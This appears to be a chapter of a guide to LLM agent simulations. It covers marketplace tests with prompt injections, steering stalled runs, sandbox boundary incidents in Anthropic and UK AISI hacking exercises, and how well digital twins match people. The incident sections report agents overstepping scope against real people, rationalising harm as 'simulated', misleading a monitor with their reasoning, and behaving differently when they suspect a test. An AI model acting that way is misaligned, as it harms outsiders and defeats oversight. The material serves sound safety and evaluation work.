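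The agents clearly preferred early offers, but the environment made this possible. Offers arrived one at a time, and an agent could pay as soon as it saw one. If the server had held all the offers until a deadline and delivered them together, as in the market where buyers saw four sellers' prices at once, replying quickly would have helped a business much less. Anyone designing a real marketplace could use the simulation to compare the two rules.

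The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained a prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the AI agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, though the strongest injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

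These results also depend partly on the environment, which passed the descriptions to customers' agents unchecked. A real platform might verify awards or remove suspicious text. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a principal should repeat the test with whichever model it plans to use. This is fairly easy because the marketplace software is free to download.

### Steering a run that stalls

Even a carefully built simulation can get stuck. In one of Ma, Sahni and colleagues' scenarios, a swimming coach announced a new timetable before the swimmers had reached the pool. The swimmers then waited for the announcement they had missed, and the run went no further.

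Ma, Sahni and colleagues wrote software that compares a run with a list of expected milestones and suggests a "nudge" when the run falls behind. A nudge either moves an agent to another place or makes it say something, and the software carries out the nudge by writing to the agent's memory. They tested seven scenarios, including a debate and a group of friends planning a trip, under six conditions. They ran each of the 42 combinations three times and scored the best run by how many of five milestones it reached.

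| Method | Average milestones reached, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.71 |
| Set-up corrected after an earlier run | 1.14 |
| Automatic nudges | 2.42 |
| Automatic nudges and corrected set-up | 2.71 |
| Nudges by a person | 3.00 |
| Nudges by a person and corrected set-up | 4.86 |

Steering clearly saves runs that would otherwise fail. But the researchers chose the milestones themselves, and a human operator who knows where a run is supposed to go can usually get it there. A score of 4.86 is therefore weak evidence about whether the events would have happened without help. The researchers also looked for plausible unscripted behaviour and found no significant difference between the conditions. That is mildly reassuring, although they did the scoring themselves and used only the best of three runs.

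Whether a nudge is harmful depends on the question the simulation is meant to answer. In the researchers' example about finding partners for a school dance, Bob wants to invite Felicia, but they are in different places. The software suggests moving her to the courtyard and having him ask again, and she turns him down. The nudge solves a practical problem but leaves the decision to her. However, the milestones are the first, second and third accepted invitations. If the principal wanted to know how many pupils would find a partner, an operator who kept nudging until the run reached all three milestones would have determined the result. Ma, Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that a similar system could steer agents towards behaviour that somebody had chosen in advance.

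Operators can do the same thing before a run starts, through the instructions they give the agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, found that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome. In one study of how people come to believe fake news, the prompts instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. When the auditors repeated five experiments under stricter rules, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed. The rules also addressed several other faults, so these results don't show how much the leading instructions alone distorted the original findings.

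When a run meant for prediction stalls, stopping it, correcting the environment and starting again is safer than nudging the agents. In the debate scenario, the agents had started in separate rooms, and the corrected version put them all in one. If nudges are unavoidable, the operator should decide beforehand which ones to allow, use the same rules for every option under comparison, and record each nudge in the report. The report should also include the number of stalled runs, because a stall may point to a real problem, such as a plan that fails if one person misses an announcement.

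| Choice | What speaks for the first | What speaks for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions, or free text | Results are easy to count | Agents can do things the builder did not foresee |
| Simultaneous moves, or turns | Nobody gains by moving last | Suits conversation and haggling |
| Game master in code, or played by a model | Consistent, so it suits money and stock | Copes with unexpected actions |
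| Tools from code or recordings, or made up by a model | Closer to the real tool's data and errors | Quick to set up, with rare failures on demand |
| Short list of search results, or long | Tests how well agents choose | Tests whether agents can also find the right option |
| Nudging a stalled run, or fixing and restarting it | Saves time when exploring ideas | Keeps the operator's expectations out of a prediction |

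## Closing the boundary, and what agents believe about it

Even a simulated environment with sensible rules can let its agents affect real people outside it. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, each discovered that agents in their exercises had acted against real people and companies. Both organizations were testing agents' hacking skills, but much of what they learned also applies to simulations that don't involve hacking.

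### Channels through a boundary

The network is the most obvious channel. If the machine running the agents can reach the internet, the agents probably can too. An operator may think a machine is offline when one forgotten route is still open.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, can also let agents act outside the sandbox. If a developer copies a live key into the clothes shop's simulation, an agent can pay a real supplier through a tool that everyone assumes is a mock.

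Live data feeds can send requests out of the sandbox as well as bring information in. For example, a simulation that checks a rival's prices every hour also sends the rival a request every hour. Live feeds also make runs harder to compare, since agents run on Monday may see different prices from agents run on Tuesday. Using a stored copy of the prices avoids both problems.

People become a channel when a message reaches someone who doesn't know it comes from a simulation. Names are also a channel, and are easier to overlook. An invented company may share its name with a real one, and an agent that gets online may find the real company and mistake it for the fictional one. This happened in one of Anthropic's exercises, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a very similar case at OpenAI, involving the same outside supplier.

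Google DeepMind's *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "permeability" for how much a sandbox interacts with the real economy. A market whose money can't be spent elsewhere has low permeability. Anthropic's employee market had high permeability in the one run whose deals the company had promised to honour. Permeability can differ between channels. For example, a simulation might receive real prices but be unable to place orders.

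High permeability can be useful, and the employee market would have been much less interesting without it. It becomes a problem when nobody chose it, or when somebody chose it without limiting what agents can do with it. Anthropic's incidents came from an opening that nobody knew about, while UK AISI had opened its boundary on purpose.

### Anthropic's accidental opening

Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computers so that it knows what safeguards they need. A model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong. Those exercises were meant to run offline, and Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But after a misunderstanding between the two companies, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection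 open.

Anthropic started checking its records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and reported in September that it had found no others of similar severity.

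| Model | Runs | Who was affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and its users, whose data the agents reached | No agent stopped on realising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The owners of 15 systems that ran harmful software the agent had published, including a security company whose database it entered | Time ran out |
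| An internal research model | 1 | A company with no connection to the exercise | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | An outside party, including one person whose personal information the agent read | The agent used up its allowance of text |

Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no sign that any agent tried to coordinate with others. The incidents therefore don't show what a group of agents would do with an open boundary, which matters for simulations with hundreds of agents.

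Several parts of the design failed together. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the exercises began, and nobody was watching the logs live. The prompts didn't specify which systems the agents could touch. The earliest incident happened in January, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by its July report had noticed nothing.

Some agents also had no working way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the agent went looking for it elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed that moment with an added instruction explaining how to end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every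 time within four turns. A working exit would probably have prevented that incident, even with the network open.

### UK AISI's deliberate opening

UK AISI wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. So it gave its agents internet access, partly to let them download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The simulated network the agents had to break into was separate from the institute's other systems.

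According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran 122 trials with seven models in late July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

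No agent broke out of the sandbox into the institute's own systems. The boundary's builders had designed it to protect the institute, and it did little to protect strangers on the internet. The institute had not told the agents to leave those strangers alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents in other runs behaved the same way with correct instructions.

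General security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed for the exercise could have caught it sooner.

An agent's actions outside the sandbox can weaken a simulation's evidence even when they harm nobody. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used what it had left. The runs were therefore not independent. An operator can reset the environment before each run, but that doesn't change outside websites. Ten connected runs give a principal much less evidence about how often something happens than ten independent ones.

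### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic argued that the models had been wrong about their situation, but perhaps reasonably, because the prompt ruled out internet access and such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

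By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault for "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also admitted that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. "Belief" is a convenient word here, but an observer can see only an agent's text and actions, and some indirect measurements of the model's internal state.

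One reason for the change was a test in which Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from the outside world to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding story. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but it almost never did so once it was pursuing a plan.

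Stronger evidence came from edited replays. The researchers stopped a recorded run just before an important decision, changed something in the record, and let the agent continue. Another model made up the responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet. By repeating this many times with different edits, they could see which information changed the agent's behaviour.

Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Without hints that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays. With them, it did so in 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the hints. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live and not a replica, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated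 way to do the same thing.

The replays also weakened the most hopeful part of the July account. Anthropic replayed the moment when the research model recognised a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the real run may have been lucky.

Finally, Anthropic built simulated copies of the situation in which the agent could solve the task only by going outside its permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for its successor Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the model running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such tasks arise in practice. The difference between the models is more informative, since they all faced the same kind of test.

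These experiments are limited because a replay starts with the agent's earlier misconduct already in its memory, which may encourage more, and because language models did most of the scoring. But the experiments don't depend on the agent's own account of itself, whereas the July explanation largely did.

I find no conflict between the two explanations as causes.

The incidents could happen only because the network was open and the agents carried on despite evidence that something was wrong. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented them. An operator can fix the network in an afternoon but can't retrain the model, so it makes sense to design the boundary as if the agent will never notice a problem.

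### Which warnings worked

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the British incident. When a long run no longer fits into a model's memory, software writes a summary of it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the volunteer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on, with simulated responses, or asked it about the situation.

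After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's replays of the same incident, inserting a warning about harm to real people before the attack reduced how often Mythos 5 started it from 83% of replays to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of comparable replays.

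Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two analyses, because Järviniemi and colleagues added their clarifications when the agent was already well into its plan. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum" and also measured it in its own incidents. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when three turns had passed since the reminder.

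Across these experiments, telling agents what they may do generally worked better than giving them evidence about what is real. In the replays of Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real, adding an old business registration lowered the rate of contact with the company only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system that outsiders had no permission to enter lowered it to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. Even so, 3 attacks in 25 after an explicit prohibition are too many for an instruction to replace a closed network.

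Some models also tried to cross boundaries during ordinary work, not only in hacking exercises, where attacking things is the task. Anthropic tested its models on ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking a simulated boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Designers of most simulated shops never set such an impossible task on purpose, but a broken tool or an overlooked rule can create one by accident.

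### When a simulation mispredicts an AI system

A company tests an AI assistant on invented invoices to learn how it will treat real ones. If the assistant believes the invoices are fake, the test may give the wrong answer even though the boundary is closed.

The error can go in either direction. An agent that thinks nothing around it is real may take risks it would avoid elsewhere, so the simulation exaggerates the danger. The simulation can also hide the danger, because an agent may behave better than usual if it suspects someone is testing its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues treat these two beliefs as separate kinds of awareness, and found both when they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges.

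Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of those runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 1% or less. But GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% rate might not carry over to the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the newer models' improvement came from better behaviour rather than better detection of tests. The same doubt applies to any assistant that behaves well in a simulated trial.

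Making the environment more realistic helps up to a point. In its earlier work, *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI took real tasks that its staff had given a coding assistant and reran them in a simulated workplace. Three Claude models, the newest an early version of Opus 4.5, could not reliably tell the simulation from the original records. But when asked, they could still tell tests of their conduct from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves gave the tests away. A realistic environment doesn't help much if the task is an obvious temptation to misbehave. For the company with the invoices, copies of last year's ordinary paperwork with a few doubtful items mixed in would make a better test than a folder of suspicious ones.

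Training may make the problem worse. Anthropic points out that many of its models' training environments are simulations, so the models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website was fake. In one episode, it used a colleague's payment card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was right about the sandbox, but a model that learns this excuse can also apply it where it is false.

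An agent's remark that its surroundings are simulated is therefore weak evidence about whether they are. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the real volunteer was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was staged, although the year really was 2026. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They also cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time during the company's real internal work.

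Asking the agent directly isn't a reliable check either. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

An agent's explanations can mislead a monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident because it believed the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

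If an assistant pays a doubtful invoice in a trial and writes that the money is probably fake, the principal should still count the payment against the assistant. The remark makes the result harder to interpret, but the assistant may write the same thing about a real invoice. Järviniemi and colleagues give similar advice to people who test models.

### Checks before and during a run

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the standard that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The checks below are based on the failures above, and most take little time compared with building the simulation.

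1. Test the isolation from where the agents will be. Using the same machine and permissions, try to reach outside addresses by every available route, and repeat the test after any change to the set-up. If a supplier built the environment, name one person who is responsible for this test, so that neither side assumes the other has done it.
2. List every opening that is deliberate, with the reason for it and the limit on its use. Agents that need a few tools can have stored copies, or access to one approved source, instead of the whole internet.
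3. Remove live credentials. Search the files that agents can read as well as the settings of their tools, and create keys that work only on mock services.
4. Check invented names against real companies, people and websites. Internet standards reserve the endings .test and .example, so nobody can register a real site under them.
5. State what is in scope, and that everything else is out of scope. The instruction should be true and should make sense whether or not the world is real, such as "pay only the suppliers on this list and contact nobody else". In long runs, repeat it regularly and include it in every summary of earlier work.
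6. Confirm that the agent can complete the task within that scope, and give it a way to stop if something breaks. Test that the way to stop works.
7. Watch the traffic while the agents are running, and give someone the authority to end a run at once. At least one monitor should judge the actions without seeing the agent's reasons for them.
8. Look for anything one run could leave behind for the next, including outside the sandbox.
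9. Record how often agents suspect a simulation or a test, and report the results separately for runs with and without such suspicions.
10. Never count an agent's statement that "this is simulated" as evidence, either that the boundary is closed or that a harmful action would not have happened in the real world.

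## Making agents that stand for people, and measuring how well they match

A company can put the AI assistant it plans to deploy directly into a sandbox, but it can't do that with a customer or a voter. An agent has to stand in for that person, so the company needs to know how often the agent answers as the person would.

### Sketches, surveys and interviews

The simplest simulated person is a demographic sketch. The researcher lists a person's age, sex, education, income and perhaps political party in the prompt, and tells the model to respond as that person, who need not exist. A more detailed agent also gets a real person's answers to a long survey, or the transcript of a long interview with them. An agent built from data about one real, identifiable person is called a digital twin.

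*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on the same people. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to experiences of arrest. The participants also completed a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions. They then played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

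For each participant, the researchers put one kind of information into a prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it 150 questions from the General Social Survey. They kept those questions out of the prompt and dropped any that overlapped closely with the interview. The figures below come from the study's November 2026 version, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The last column divides each score by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

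| Source of the answers | Answers that matched the person's | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic sketch | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

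The demographic sketch did hardly better than always giving the most popular answer. Survey answers and interviews worked equally well overall, though interviews were better for questions about work and religion, and surveys for questions about attitudes. The interviews could also have been shorter, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

A principal that already has detailed survey answers from its customers therefore has little reason to pay for interviews instead, although having both is better. Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which comes to $60,000 for a sample of 1,000.

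### What the 85% figure means

The 2024 version of the study, which used an older model, reported that the interview agents were 85% accurate. Like the last column of the table, that figure is raw accuracy divided by people's own consistency, so it doesn't mean that the agents gave the right answer 85% of the time. People often repeat it without explaining this. The same calculation in the 2026 version gives 69.4 / 79.5, or 87%.

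Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, because an agent can't match both answers when someone answers the same question differently two weeks later. But the division also raises the scores of weak methods. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this scale, so the interview accounts for only 12 of the 87 points. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the older version, in which demographic agents reached about 70%. Anyone who uses such a figure to sell simulated people should also be able to state the raw accuracy, the human consistency and the score of a simple guess.

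The agents did worse in money games, such as one where a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, no better than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. Interview and survey data didn't help. The agents' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money, an error researchers call hyper-rationality. This is a concern for the clothes shop, since buying trousers is also a decision about money.

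### A larger test with much weaker twins

The most thorough test of digital twins so far gave a less favorable result. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, which took each person nearly two and a half hours to complete. They then ran 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. The people and their twins answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

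They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answered 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scored 83%. The twins, which used extensive personal data, averaged 74.8%, barely better than a model given a demographic sketch (74.6%) or no information about the person (73.4%). Random answers averaged 62.9%.

The twins were a little better than demographic sketches at ranking people. The usual measure is the correlation r, which is 0 if the twins' answers don't help predict who will answer higher or lower and 1 if they follow the real answers in a perfect straight line. The average correlation was 0.20 for the twins and 0.15 for the sketches. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A demographic sketch might predict 3 for both, and the twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions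 are one point off, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

The two studies got different results partly because they tested agents on different kinds of questions. In the Stanford study by Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Many of the Columbia questions had much less to do with anything the twins had been told. The studies also used different main models, but this seems to matter less, because the Columbia team tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no set-up produced an average correlation above 0.23.

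People are also hard to predict by any method. The Columbia team trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to the same question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation of 0.20 is low, but it looks better compared with that result.

### Why averages can match when individuals don't

Errors about individuals can cancel out in the total. Suppose that 50 of the shop's 100 regular customers would buy trousers at $18, and the simulation also predicts 50 buyers, but half of them are the wrong people. The sales forecast is still exactly right, and the shop needs only that total to decide on a price. A mailing list based on the same simulation would be nearly worthless.

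Averaging does not cancel out errors that are mostly in the same direction. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than real people and considered targeted advertising less intrusive, so a technology company that tested a product on them would probably get too favourable a response. Across all outcomes, the twins' averages were about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people. Simulating more twins would not make the averages more accurate, because the new twins would have the same biases.

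Comparisons between groups can be wrong even when most individual answers are right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet its errors distorted the final estimate by roughly 30%. Margins of error that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 40% of the time. This happens when the model's errors are linked to whatever the researcher is comparing, for instance if it overestimates what older customers will pay and underestimates what younger ones will.

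### Why variety shrinks

Simulated people also resemble each other too much. In 154 of the Columbia study's 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's. One cause is that a model can give every member of a group the group's most likely answer. If 60% of the real group would agree with a statement, 100% of the simulated group then agrees.

A badly chosen description can make this worse. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 759 agents whether they shred or burn personal documents. When the personas described a general attitude to privacy, 461 agents chose the top of a five-point scale, and 125 mentioned practical matters such as not owning a shredder. When the researchers wrote personas specifically for this questionnaire, 754 chose the top, and only one mentioned lacking the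 equipment.

Better information about people restores some of the variety. In the Stanford study, the spread of the agents' answers was 70% of the real spread with demographic sketches and 87% with interviews and surveys combined. But the agents' attitudes were still too closely tied to political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 among agents given sketches and 0.38 among those given the fullest information. Newer models aren't always better at preserving variety, since the older GPT-4o lost little of it even with sketches.

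Too little variety is tolerable when a shop wants to estimate average sales, but not when it wants to know how many customers an $18 price would drive away. Those customers are at the edge of the distribution, where the simulation has too few people.

### Effects that come out too large

Principals often care more about what a change would do than about what people think now, and simulations usually exaggerate the effects of a change. In the Stanford study's five experiments, agents based on demographic sketches overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and agents based on interviews and surveys by 4.9.

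*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) replayed Facebook's 2010 voting experiment with 20,000 agents. The simulation made the effect of a reminder about ten times too large and, more importantly, understated the share of the effect that came through friends. In the real experiment, reminders produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through friends of the people who saw them, a ratio of 1 to 4.7. In the simulation, the ratio was about 1 to 0.4. A campaign relying on the simulation might simply buy as many reminders as possible, although the real result suggests choosing people with many close friends.

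Part of the tenfold difference may come from the simulation's setup rather than from the agents. They saw the reminder for up to 30 days, whereas Facebook's users saw it once, and they had no jobs or children to distract them from voting. But a principal who had only the simulated figure could not have known how much to subtract.

Li and colleagues tested twelve models on 30 findings from older studies of security and privacy, such as whether people reveal more on a playful website than on a formal one. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Bigger models often scored lower than smaller ones. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61. The researchers suspect that more capable models are worse at imitating the shortcuts people take when they click through a privacy notice.

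In Li and colleagues' behaviour tests, a score of 50 means that the change made no difference to the agents, and the average score was 56. The formula also gives more points for a larger effect, however large the original effect was. If 70% of agents reveal something on the playful site and 50% on the formal one, the simulation scores 54. To score above 95, it would need more than 60 times as many agents to reveal it on one site as on the other. The high scores for some of these tests may therefore reflect exaggeration more than realism.

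### When a correct answer may be a memory

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers use to test it, so a model that reproduces a famous result may have memorized it rather than predicted how people behave. Facebook's experiment appeared in *Nature* in 2012, long before anyone trained the models in the replay. Their matching the direction of its effect is therefore weak evidence that they could predict the effect of a new campaign.

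People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. In the Columbia study, the twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a newly designed one, which looks like recall of the classic result.

Few researchers check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which compared the models' predictions for new scenarios with humans' predictions. They also describe a replication of 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also showed effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. A model that nearly always predicts an effect will be right about most published experiments, because journals tend to publish experiments that found one.

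The obvious remedy is to ask about events after the model's training. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) did this with three Pew polls from January to April 2026, on subjects such as military action in Venezuela and Iran. Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to make a twin of each respondent. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) explains that having one twin per person lets the organisation see which groups the model misrepresents.

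The twins' results differed from the human ones by 12 percentage points on average. A poll of about ten random people would be that accurate on a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, which is close to the Columbia estimate. The error was 16 points for Republicans, 15 for Black adults and 14 for Democrats. The worst of the three polls, with an error of nearly 15 points, included factual questions about international affairs and the US Constitution. One likely reason for the larger error is that the twins answered too many of these questions correctly, as they did in the Columbia study.

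Elections provide another fair test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with ordinary polling averages in 14 races. The typical error in the winning margin was 8.3 points for the simulations and 6.4 for the polls. The sample is small, and Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people. Still, the difference is smaller than simulation's harshest critics might expect.

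### Correcting a simulation with real people

A principal can measure a simulation's error and subtract it. This takes a sample of real people who answer the question themselves and whose twins answer it too:

corrected estimate = simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) among the people measured both ways

Suppose 61% of a large simulated population favours a plan. In a sample of 400 real people, 52% favour it, while 60% of their simulated twins do. The twins overstate support by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 61 − 8 = 53%.

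Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that this method, called prediction-powered inference, works even if the twins are badly biased, because the human sample measures the bias. The sum can be reordered as 52 + (61 − 60) = 53. The estimate is the real people's 52% plus one point, because this sample's twins were slightly less favourable than the simulated population. If the twins had been 20 points too positive in both groups, the estimate would still be 53%.

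The twins can make the estimate more precise, but only if their answers vary from person to person in the way real answers do. Otherwise they add noise. With twins whose answers are as spread out as people's but correlate with them at only 0.2, the basic formula would make 400 people worth only 250. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every simulated number by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = λ · simulated mean + average of (real − λ · simulated)

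At λ = 0 the formula uses only the human answers, and at λ = 1 it is the basic version. The software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so in theory the result is never worse than using the human answers alone. According to *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), the best λ depends closely on the correlation between real and simulated answers. If λ were 0.2 in the example, the estimate would be 52.2% instead of 53%.

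With the best weight and an unlimited supply of cheap twins, a sample of n people is as informative as a larger sample of

n / (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.2, a sample of 400 people gives about as much information as a sample of 417. At 0.8, it gives as much as a sample of 1,111, which would save a lot of money, but the average correlation for the twins in the Columbia study was far below 0.8.

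In practice, the gains have been small. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, giving the models demographic details to work from. Language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average, making 400 people as informative as about 411. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers increased it by about 7% to 12%. Language models have an advantage when a question is new and there are no earlier answers to train on. For a question about how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

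The correction works only if the 400 people and the simulated population represent the same public, and if the 400 answers were not used to build the twins. If the people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse, the corrected figure can be biased, as in any other survey.

The correction also only moves the estimate towards the data that real people provided. If the shop asks 400 customers whether they would pay $18, the corrected estimate reflects what customers say they would do. To estimate what they would actually do, the shop needs real sales at $18 from at least one branch.

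### Is validation an unsolved problem?

Critics and defenders mostly accept the same evidence but disagree about what it will lead to. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed the field critically in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, and called validation "the central challenge" in the title of the version published in 2026. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that these simulations need robustness audits before anyone draws scientific claims from them.

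Hullman and colleagues sharpen the critics' case by arguing that, before replacing people with a model, a researcher would have to show that the model has not already seen the test material and that its errors don't distort the quantity being studied. The second condition is harder to show, and a researcher who could be sure of it would have little need for the simulation. A model that matches people on some questions may still differ from them on others.

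By contrast, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists five problems and describes all of them as tractable. The simulated people vary too little, are biased, and give answers that please whoever is asking. They can also produce humanlike results through processes unlike those in humans, and they may fail in unfamiliar situations. For now, the paper recommends cautious use in exploratory work such as pilot studies.

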